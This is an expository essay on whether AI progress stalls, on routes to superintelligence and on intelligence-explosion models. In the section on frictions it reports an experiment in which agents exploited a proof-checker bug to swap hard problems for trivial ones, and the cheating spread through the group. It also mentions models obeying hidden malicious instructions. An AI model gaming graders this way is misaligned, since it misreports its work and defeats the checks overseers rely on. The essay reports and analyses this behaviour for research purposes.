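The idea of getting stuck on a hill comes from biology. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured combinations of genes as points on the ground and fitness, roughly how well organisms survive and reproduce, as height. Natural selection keeps changes that help, so it moves a population uphill. The population stops at a local peak, where every small change lowers fitness, even if a much higher peak is nearby. Wright suggested that small, isolated populations might drift downhill by chance and so escape.

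Suppose seven designs stand in a row, with heights 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 6 and 9. A climber who starts at 1 and only goes up moves to 3, then to 5, and stops there because the next design is a 4. To get from there to 9, the climber must either go down through 4 and 2 or jump three places to the 6. The starting point also matters, because a climber who starts at the 2 and takes the steeper way up goes to 6 and then 9.

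The climber can't tell from the heights reached so far that the climb is about to stop. Heights of 1, 3 and 5 suggest that 7 and 9 come next, and on a different row with heights 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, they would. The two rows are identical up to the third step, so forecasters need evidence about ground that nobody has reached, whether they extend the trend line or predict a dead end.

### Dreyfus and the tree

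In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus expected AI research to reach a dead end. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. He contrasted climbing a tree, which can only go so far, with approaching the speed of light, where further gains are always possible but each is harder than the last.

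In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell gives a version of the remark about a monkey, which Dreyfus credited to his brother Stuart. She calls the mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus repeated the point in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), where he wrote that climbing a hill gives a man no assurance of reaching the sky.

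The comparison shows only that early success doesn't guarantee final success. Showing that a path ends takes evidence about the path itself, and Dreyfus had some in 1965. A celebrated chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner. Human players also seemed to think differently from programs. One player, asked to think aloud, began by noticing an undefended rook, and there was no sign that he had checked the pieces one by one. Dreyfus concluded that people use a vague awareness of the whole board, which digital computers could not have. He thought these machines were near their limit, and expected them to fail completely at ordinary language and at recognising varied or distorted patterns, and to manage little in chess, Go and advanced mathematics.

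Most of these predictions failed. Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching through huge numbers of moves, which Dreyfus called "counting out", so a machine can match a person's ability by a different method. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, revisited the four fields that Dreyfus had described as stagnant and judged that neural networks now outperform people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition, but not in problem solving. Two years later AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

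But Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he was criticising. The hand-written problem solvers of the 1960s did not develop into today's systems, which learn patterns from examples. Their method was close to a dead end, but he was wrong to think the digital computer was too, because it could also run neural networks. The optimists were also wrong, at least about timing. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

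### LeCun's off-ramp

Yann LeCun (2023) used a road instead of a tree in *On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp*. According to OODA Loop's *Meta's AI chief*, he has also called language models "a distraction, a dead end". He accepts that they are useful, but his metaphor implies that developing them further won't bring human-level AI any closer.

Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) summarises LeCun's reasons. He argues that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He also argues that they use a fixed amount of computation on every response, and that their mistakes accumulate as tasks get more complex. His alternative is the world model, a system that learns how the world works by observing it and can predict the effects of its own actions. He left Meta to build such systems at a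 company called AMI, and still considered language models a dead end in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

*追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of work on world models, describes a 2024 experiment that illustrates the problem. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model gave reasonable routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. It seems to have learned descriptions of journeys without forming the kind of accurate map that lets a driver work out another route.

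This is good evidence that a model can give correct answers without a usable picture of the world. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, since this one had learned only from directions. Mitchell, whom 蒋 also quotes, agrees that language models make many mistakes about space and physical situations, but she isn't convinced that world models are the solution. She says "world model" has become a name for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows what such a model should contain or whether it would produce general intelligence.

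### Why dead ends may be rarer than they look

In a row of seven designs, the climber can go only left or right, but training a large neural network can move in billions of directions, one for each of the network's adjustable numbers.

A point where the ground is level is a peak only if the ground curves down in every direction. If it curves up in even one, the climber can keep climbing that way, as a walker can from a mountain pass. If each of n directions is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the probability that all of them curve down is 2^−n. That is 1/4 for two directions, about one in a thousand for ten and about one in 10^30 for a hundred.

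In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues made an argument of this kind about neural networks. Training reduces error, so it moves toward valleys instead of peaks, but the mathematics is the same. They argued that the main obstacle was saddle points, the equivalent of mountain passes, rather than valleys where the error is still high. Training can become very slow on the flat ground around a saddle point, but it doesn't have to stop there.

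A lot depends on the assumption that each direction is equally likely to curve up or down. Near the top of a high mountain, most directions lead down. If each of 100 directions independently has a 99 percent chance of curving down, all of them curve down about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). If the directions tend to curve the same way, adding more of them does less to help the search find a way up.

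The bigger difficulty is that the result concerns one network learning one task, not a whole research programme. Height in that landscape measures success at the task, such as predicting text, whereas LeCun uses height to mean human-level ability. Training could produce the best text predictor a network can be, without getting stuck on a local peak, and that predictor might still be unable to load a dishwasher.

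A research programme can also move in different directions, by changing things such as its data, network design, memory, tools or training method. It has perhaps dozens of these options rather than billions, and no one knows how likely any of them is to work. Even so, a field with many things left to change is probably less likely to be stuck than a man at the top of a tree. Developers of language models have already changed their training method. They used to rely mostly on imitating text, and they now add reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems.

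Researchers also have an option that Wright's populations lack, which is to walk downhill on purpose. A new method often starts out worse than the old one, and somebody has to pay for the years in the valley. LeCun's company is an attempt to do this. The field as a whole gets stuck only if nobody makes such attempts, or if all of them fail. (A change of paradigm is also one of the usual routes on lists of paths to superintelligence.)

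### The dead-end claim in 2026

LeCun has narrowed his claim. In 2025 he listed reasoning among the missing abilities. By October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he was telling an audience in Seoul that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most of the real world is much less predictable than language. He said that no robot can yet do a task without training for it, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though any teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

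The Riemann proof came the following month and surprised even people who expected rapid progress. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls being asked at dinner the night before whether such a proof was still several years away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had expected it in 2035. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test.

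Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, objects that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months and that the AI could not have done it alone. He adds that the result doesn't mean AGI has arrived. Both points are reasonable, although Alpöge himself wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But neither supports the dead-end claim about mathematics, because a method that had stalled would not have settled, even with expert guidance, a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years.

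The proof also weakens two of LeCun's supporting arguments, about accumulating errors and fixed computation. Lean catches mistakes in the proof, so they don't accumulate. Without that checking, a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake in each of its 17 million lines would make the probability of a correct proof about one in 24 million. A model can also do more computation on a hard problem by writing more words or symbols, even though the amount it does for each one is roughly fixed.

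None of this answers his point about the physical world. The comparison with a teenager is uneven, but the unevenness supports him, because the teenager has already spent about sixteen years watching things fall and moving around, which is the experience he says language models lack. There is also no automatic checker for a folded shirt, as Lean is for a proof, and attempts in the real world are slow. But those difficulties would hold back any method, including his own, so slow progress in robotics doesn't show that language models in particular are to blame.

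Whether LeCun is right also depends on what counts as a language model. If the term means a network that only learns to predict text, he may well be right, but the leading developers have already gone beyond such networks. If it covers everything developed from them, including some future model that learns from video and controls a robot, his claim is far bolder, as bold as the one Dreyfus wrongly made about digital computers.

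## Lists of possible routes to superintelligence

If language models reach a dead end, superintelligence could still arrive some other way, and several forecasters have listed possible routes. Their metaphor is a destination with several roads leading to it, and they describe what would carry people along each road and what could block it.

### Bostrom's five routes

The best-known list comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described five routes:

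- Artificial intelligence: developers write or train software that thinks, whether or not it resembles a brain.
- Whole brain emulation: researchers make what Edge describes as a very detailed 3D map of an actual brain, then run a working model of it on a computer.
- Biological enhancement: people raise human intelligence itself, for example by selecting embryos with favourable genes.
- Brain-computer interfaces: implants connect a brain directly to a computer, so that a person can draw on the machine's speed and memory.
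- Networks and organisations: better tools and institutions link people and machines, so that the whole group thinks better.

According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought biological enhancement might produce only a weak form of superintelligence, and considered brain-computer interfaces unlikely to lead to it. A faster connection to a computer helps little if the brain can't make sense of the extra data any faster.

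He also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, a year of thinking would take about 53 minutes. Collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks much better, roughly in the way that people think better than chimpanzees do. One route can lead to more than one form, since an emulated brain on a fast computer would be a speed superintelligence, and a million copies of it could form a collective superintelligence.

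By 2026 artificial intelligence was far ahead of the other routes. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of all the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't show how each neuron behaves. Brain implants let some paralysed people control a computer or speak through one, but they restore lost abilities and don't create superhuman ones. Some companies offer to rank embryos by genetic scores for intelligence, but the children take about twenty years to grow up. Networks and organisations have changed the most, because many now include AI agents, which makes this route hard to separate from artificial intelligence.

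### DeepMind's definition of superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), Genewein and colleagues assume that developers have already built AI about as capable as a typical person, and ask how it could advance to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They do not consider biological routes.

As mentioned earlier, they require a superintelligence to beat tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010. They add that it should also finish sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten. They specify 2010 because experts with later technology could in principle build a superintelligence first and have it solve the problem.

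The system must surpass human experts on virtually all tasks, which rules out AlphaFold, which is superhuman only at predicting protein structures. An AI that only matched human experts at everything would also fall short, although other authors might call it superintelligent. But one superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so an organisation of AIs that are individually no better than people could qualify.

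Genewein and colleagues admit that nobody could run such a test in practice, because it would take thousands of experts and many years. People might have a superintelligence without being sure of it, especially if they gave it only ordinary tasks.

They think AI is unlikely to stop at the human level, because digital minds have advantages that grow as computers improve. Digital minds can take in information faster (today's language models read several books in seconds), think faster and hold more in working memory. They can also move to a better computer. People can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, so one trained specialist can become a thousand as quickly as the programs can be started. The copies can then pool their experience. If they are similar enough, they can share the changes that learning makes to their networks, whereas a human expert has to put knowledge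 into words and wait for students to learn it.

Some of these advantages have limits. Watching a recording of someone else's decisions doesn't always teach a learner to make good ones. Thinking faster doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. The AI researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that slow human communication is partly a strength, because it forces people to form compact, abstract ideas that machines with fast connections may never need.

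### The four routes from human-level AI

| Route | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, bigger models and more data | How much capability each increase buys |
| Paradigm shift | Researchers find a very different kind of AI | What it would be, and when |
| Groups of agents | Many AIs form something like a company or a market | How abilities emerge in such complex systems |
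| Recursive improvement | AI helps to develop better AI, which helps more | Whether the process explodes, fades or does something in between |

Scaling is the only route with a long record to extrapolate from, but Genewein and colleagues warn against assuming that more computing power is enough by itself. Chess engines play better on faster computers, but no computer could search every possible game, and the engines are strong because they have learned which moves to ignore.

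The second route is a paradigm shift, which they distinguish from the gradual evolution of present methods. Giving a language model a longer memory, or letting it keep learning after release, would be evolution, and they expect some such additions to be necessary just to reach AGI. A paradigm shift would be something like a new network design or brain-like hardware. They say predicting one is close to impossible, so this entry is mainly a reminder that forecasts based on current methods could be wrong.

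They divide recursive improvement into three kinds and compare each to a way that humans became more capable. AI can improve the code and chips of its successors, which is like genetic evolution. It can produce knowledge that later systems reuse, such as proofs, software and training data, which is like culture. Or AIs can specialise and put the resources they save into further specialisation, as farming freed some people to do other work. Human genes change slowly, so culture did most of the work in recent millennia. AI developers can rewrite an AI's "genes" whenever they like. (Whether such loops accelerate or fade is a mathematical question that belongs with the intelligence explosion.)

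### How fast effective compute grows

The scaling route depends on effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues estimate is growing about tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly growth from better hardware (1.5×), higher spending (2.5×) and better algorithms (3×) to get 11.25, which they round down. Ten years of tenfold growth would increase effective compute by a factor of 10 billion. For every copy of an AI that people can run today, they could then run 10 billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

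Errors in the factors also multiply. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate that puts the gain from algorithms at a factor of 6 a year instead of 3. That would double the overall growth factor to 22.5 a year and make the ten-year total about a thousand times larger (2^10 = 1,024). The overall growth estimate is therefore much more useful for the next year or two than for the next decade.

The hardware factor is the most secure, since it has held for about sixty years. The algorithm factor is the hardest to measure. Researchers usually estimate it by measuring how much less computing power it now takes to match an old result, such as a 2012 program's accuracy at labelling photographs. A reduction on an old task does not necessarily mean an equal reduction for the most advanced systems.

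Of the three, investment growth is the least secure over a decade. At 2.5 times a year, investment would grow more than 9,500-fold in ten years, so a company that now spends $10 billion a year would have to spend about $95 trillion, most of the world's annual output. Investment growth has to slow well before then. Hardware and algorithms alone would increase effective compute 4.5 times a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 4. At that rate, effective compute would still grow a millionfold in ten years, but this is 10,000 times less than the headline figure.

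### Seven frictions and what opposes them

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow or stop progress, along with forces that work against each one. They don't say how likely any of the seven is to slow or stop progress despite those forces.

The first is a shortage of data. Developers may use up the supply of high-quality human text later this decade, and models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. The remedy is to make AI produce better data than it would on a first attempt. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became superhuman at chess by playing itself. It searched ahead for better moves than its network first produced, and trained the network on them. This works best in areas such as chess and mathematics, where a computer can check the output.

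The second friction is that demand for money, chips, energy and data centre sites may outgrow supply. But revenue from AI can fund further investment, and research makes AI more efficient. This friction affects scaling the most. A route that depends on new ideas could work with slower growth in spending.

Third, large neural networks may not be enough, even with the additions that developers have made to them. Models still state falsehoods confidently, follow malicious instructions hidden in what they read, and struggle to learn continuously. But all of these problems have eased as developers extended the current approach, and AI below human level could help researchers find a different approach.

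The fourth is that research gets harder as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues answer that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after a little over a year.

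That answer is partly circular. Most of the tenfold growth comes from better chips and algorithms, which depend on research, so it slows if research gets harder. If only spending grew, at 2.5 times a year, it would take about three years to provide 18 times as many artificial researchers, and at a higher cost. That is still much faster than the growth in human researchers, which took decades, so the answer still holds, though less strongly. But the artificial researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

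The fifth friction is the most speculative. Co-author Alexander Lerchner suggests that an AI trained on human ideas may be unable to form truly new ones. He and his colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They doubt that it could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. If they are right, an AI would have to learn from raw observations and experiments, at the pace of the physical world. The claim is hard to assess because no individual human developed all of this science alone either, and it took a whole society centuries. Genewein and colleagues accept that large groups of AIs might exceed the human level even if this barrier limits each member.

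Sixth, developers may run out of ways to measure progress. An AI can't improve by trial and error without something to grade its attempts, and people can't easily grade work that is better than their own. Strong AI also finds flaws in automatic graders. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. AI could help write new tests and watch for cheating, but no one has yet shown how to make tests that cover general ability, work far above the human level and can't be gamed.

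The last friction is that people may deliberately slow AI development, for example after an accident or because the public turns against it. Economic and military competition discourages this, since each country or company fears that its rivals will carry on.

Genewein and colleagues still think progress is unlikely to stop exactly at the human level, because several frictions would have to become complete barriers at the same point. They expect, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence.

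### Superintelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative to the single, very intelligent machine found in most discussions of superintelligence. In this model, many AI systems each do a particular job, such as translating text or designing an aircraft part, and one of these jobs is developing new services.

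His argument starts from the claim that AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including those that make up AI research. Better AI will then speed up the development of further AI, but the improvement takes place across a whole industry of tools and projects, so no single system has to rewrite itself. The slides for his talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, sum this up in the line "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". A collection of services is general if it can supply a service for any task, even if no member of the collection can do everything.

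Drexler thought this arrangement would be safer. A translation system might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it only turns one text into another and needs no plans for the future of the world. Developers can test a stable product before they release it, which is harder with a system that keeps changing itself. But he accepted that such services could help people do harm or build the dangerous agents he hoped to avoid.

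Part of Drexler's model describes 2026 well. AI companies are automating their own research one task at a time, and OpenAI's agents are much better at some of those tasks than at others. He was less accurate about demand for general agents, which he thought would offer no compelling value. The leading companies sell single models that can write both business plans and software. Customers evidently value a system that can take on a vague, open-ended goal without someone first choosing and connecting a dozen services. Companies seem to want such agents, though Drexler may still be right that superintelligence doesn't require them.

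### Markets, companies and societies of AI

Genewein and colleagues consider two ways to organise a group of human-level AIs. One is a market. Nenad Tomašev and others at Google DeepMind have described "virtual agent economies", in which AI agents buy and sell work from each other. An agent that needs a legal document checked could invite bids, and prices would direct computing power to wherever agents will pay most for it. No one has to understand the whole system, just as no one plans all of a city's food deliveries. A related idea is that the first AGI could be a group like this, in which no single agent is general but the members' combined skills are.

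The other way is central control. Human organisations need layers of managers because a chief executive can talk to only a few people at a time. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, and the employees might all be copies of one model with the same aims.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call a single, godlike mind "almost certainly wrong" as a picture of superintelligence. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people build on what others had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing what the whole system did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions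 of people working with even more AI agents, and they want as much effort to go into the institutions around agents as into the agents themselves.

Their most interesting evidence is that individual reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out something like a debate when they work on hard problems, with different points of view questioning and correcting each other. This behavior emerged when developers rewarded the models for correct answers, without training them to debate. The models became more accurate when researchers encouraged more of it.

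This supports the claim that good reasoning resembles a conversation. It is weaker evidence that superintelligence will be a society, because one model supplies all the voices. The historical argument has a similar weakness. Humans had to become more capable through groups because they couldn't enlarge their brains or copy what was in them. AI developers can do both with their models, so the next leap might not have to be social even if every past one was.

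### How a group can beat its members

A group can do better than its best member in several ways, and simple arithmetic shows what each one needs.

Voting can cancel out mistakes. If 11 agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 92 percent of the time. But if the agents are copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time, the same as one agent.

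Repeated attempts raise the chance of solving a problem. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of proving a theorem, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4 percent chance of producing at least one proof. Somebody then has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy for proofs, because a program can check them, but hard for business plans.

A group can also divide the work, but steps that have to happen in order limit how much time this saves. If those steps make up a tenth of a project, 1,000 agents can finish it at most 9.9 times as fast as one, and a million agents only about 10 times as fast.

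Finally, members can specialise, which is a large part of how human organisations outperform individuals. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear how well this carries over to AI. Today's AI "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions, so most of the gain comes from working in parallel. Perfect copying, otherwise an advantage, is a drawback here because copies bring no new knowledge or habits of thought.

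### What coordination costs

Every extra member also has to keep track of what the others are doing. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 8 agents have 28 and 32 agents have 496. The engineer Fred Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book on managing software projects, that adding people to a late project can make it later.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the same effect in AI. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications and counted the tokens (pieces of text) that the agents processed. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose, while the total rose throughout. This doesn't show that teams of eight produced the best software, and the experiment used only one model.

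Wu and colleagues also tried a remedy from Brooks, a "surgical team" in which a coordinator hands out the work and the specialists talk mostly to the coordinator. If all messages go through the coordinator, a team of 32 needs 31 links instead of 496. The surgical team did about as well as other ways of organising agents and used a similar number of tokens, but it took longer.

The best measurements of performance come from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had about the same total budget of reasoning steps as the single agent. The results for four of the sets show how much depends on the task:

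| Task | Success rate of one agent | Success rate of best kind of team | Relative change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can read regulatory filings while another searches the news, but making an object in Minecraft does not divide well. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting was necessary, and the team used up its budget on messages.

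Teams also spread mistakes. By a measure based on the agents' transcripts, errors grew 17.2 times in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator that checked their work. But these figures reflect the extra work that poor coordination causes, and teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to do worse than one agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Better models will pass that mark on more and more tasks, which seems to weaken the case for the collective route. But people would presumably give a group of human-level AIs problems that no single one can solve, where the single-agent success rate is close to zero and so far below 45 percent.

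The experiment also held the total budget fixed, so it shows whether a team is a better use of the same resources. The collective route assumes that resources grow and that people use them to run millions of extra agents. It therefore depends on whether a million agents do better than a thousand, which tests of small teams using 2025 models can't show. Ethan Mollick's agents wrote themselves 87,000 words of rules when he asked them to polish their work, which suggests that AI organisations can become as bureaucratic as human ones.

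### Whether the routes are separate

DeepMind's four routes are more like different aspects of progress than separate paths, and a single project could follow all of them. For example, a company could buy more chips and use them to run a million AI researchers, who discover a new kind of network that makes better AI researchers. Scaling describes the inputs, a paradigm shift is a kind of discovery, a group of agents is a way of organising work, and recursive improvement depends on who does the work.

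Genewein and colleagues say that the routes can run in parallel and strengthen each other, and their definitions of the routes overlap. Better algorithms account for a factor of 3 in the growth of effective compute, so the scaling route already includes a good deal of research. One of their three kinds of recursive improvement is a group of agents that reinvests what it saves.

Bostrom's routes are easier to tell apart, but progress on one can help another. Smarter people or better organisations could speed up work on AI and on brain emulation. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* predicts that attempts to emulate a brain would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before they succeeded, so researchers who set out to emulate a brain would reach superintelligence through AI instead.

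Overlap between the routes affects forecasts. Bostrom argued that having several routes makes it more likely that people will reach superintelligence by at least one of them. If four routes each have a 30 percent chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent (1 − 0.7^4). If they all depend on the same supply of chips and electricity, and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30 percent. DeepMind's four routes share most of their frictions. A ban or a chip shortage would affect all of them, though not equally. A forecaster who treats the routes as independent will be too confident. Links between routes can also raise the odds, since success on one can restart another that had stalled.

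Neither list gives dates or probabilities for its routes. DeepMind's starts at AGI, so it leaves out an AI that becomes superhuman at research while remaining worse than most people at something else. It also assumes that researchers will learn to make AI safe enough to use, which the paper describes as a substantial working assumption. If they don't, companies may be unable to trust the millions of artificial researchers that several of the routes require.

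Lists differ in what they count as a route. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, devote separate sections to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, as well as to a "system of systems" and to pathways not followed. All three products would fall under the same route on DeepMind's list. A list by company is less useful for explaining how AI improves, but it would help someone who wants to know which company is likely to get there first and which ones a government would have to regulate.

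## The intelligence explosion: the argument and its mathematics

Recursive improvement, one of DeepMind's four routes, could explode, fade or settle into steady growth, because each round builds on the results of the last. Since 1950 people have compared processes like this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. Later writers turned the comparison into an argument with premises, and then into equations that give the conditions for runaway AI progress.

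### From neutrons to machines

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) was the first to use the chain reaction as a metaphor, in answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. He compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor, and an idea to a neutron entering from outside. In a small pile the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too, though he didn't regard the comparison as a convincing argument.

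Turing's chain reaction happens inside one mind, which has more and more ideas but doesn't become a better mind. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, applied the idea to machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. He thought people would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, which might lead to utopia or to human extermination. He still wanted people to build such a machine, and his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

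*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) added to the analogy the neutron multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in the pile. If k is 0.9, 100 neutrons lead to 90, then 81, and the reaction dies out. If k is above 1, the reaction grows.

Enrico Fermi's pile, in Chicago in December 1942, was the first in which k passed 1. Fermi's team slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons. After each pull the neutron level rose and then levelled off, but after the final pull, of twelve inches, it kept climbing. By then k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

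It grew this slowly because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of the fragments of split atoms. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster. A doubling takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how long a generation lasts. The speed of the process in AI likewise depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it adds.

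Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes for AI:

- If k is below 1, the result is a fizzle. Each gain takes far more effort than the last, and a million artificial geniuses achieve little more than one.
- If k is slightly above 1, the result is combustion. AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, which might come to double in size every month or every year.
- If k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, the result is an explosion. An AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

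He added that he didn't intend an argument by analogy, and pointed out two ways the comparison fails. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate that his pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and nobody can do a calculation like that for AI. An AI with goals of its own might also work around whatever is slowing it down, whereas uranium doesn't push the control rod back out.

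### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good's famous passage is only a few sentences long and leaves some steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
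4. Each new machine can do the same, and the gains do not shrink too fast from one machine to the next.
5. Machines will therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

The explosion depends on the gains not shrinking too quickly, a condition Good didn't state. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer. If the gains are instead 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level.

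In one of the cases in between, the first gain is 10 percent, and the later gains are a half, a third, a quarter of that first gain, and so on. Intelligence then has no upper limit, but it takes a sequence of about 60 billion billion machines to increase it a hundredfold. In all these cases, every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful statement of the argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued as follows:

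1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is more cautious than it sounds. Good had expected his machine by 2000. Every line also applies only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build others. A war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them.

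Chalmers supports the step from AI to AI+ by arguing that people will probably produce AI by a method they can improve, as developers usually can with a program or a learning algorithm. With some other methods, improvement doesn't yield greater intelligence. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at it, and copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent.

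The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is a stronger form of Good's unstated condition. Chalmers's main evidence is that Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of the kind, even though Turing's design ability was not so far above average.

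He saw that the thesis depends on how one measures intelligence, since an argument that works on one scale can fail on the logarithm of that scale. He also showed, as Scott Alexander did later, that the argument doesn't need a single scale. An ability such as programming is enough if it helps produce more of itself and is linked to the abilities people care about. Anyone who uses this version still has to show that a machine vastly better at programming would also be better at, say, medicine or war.

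### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom put the same issue as a fraction in *Superintelligence*. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, states it as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. With 100 units of effort a year and a recalcitrance of 20, intelligence rises by 5 units a year.

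When the AI does the design work, effort and recalcitrance both change as it improves. If effort doubles to 200 and recalcitrance doubles to 40, intelligence still rises by 5 units a year. If effort doubles but recalcitrance reaches only 25, intelligence rises by 8 units a year.

The ratio holds by the definition of recalcitrance, so any forecast has to come from further claims about how effort and recalcitrance will change. Under one set of assumptions, intelligence in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

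### The growth equation

Suppose that effort is proportional to the AI's capability, A, and that recalcitrance is proportional to A^(1−r) for some number r. Dividing one by the other gives the equation that most models of the intelligence explosion use:

dA/dt = kA^r

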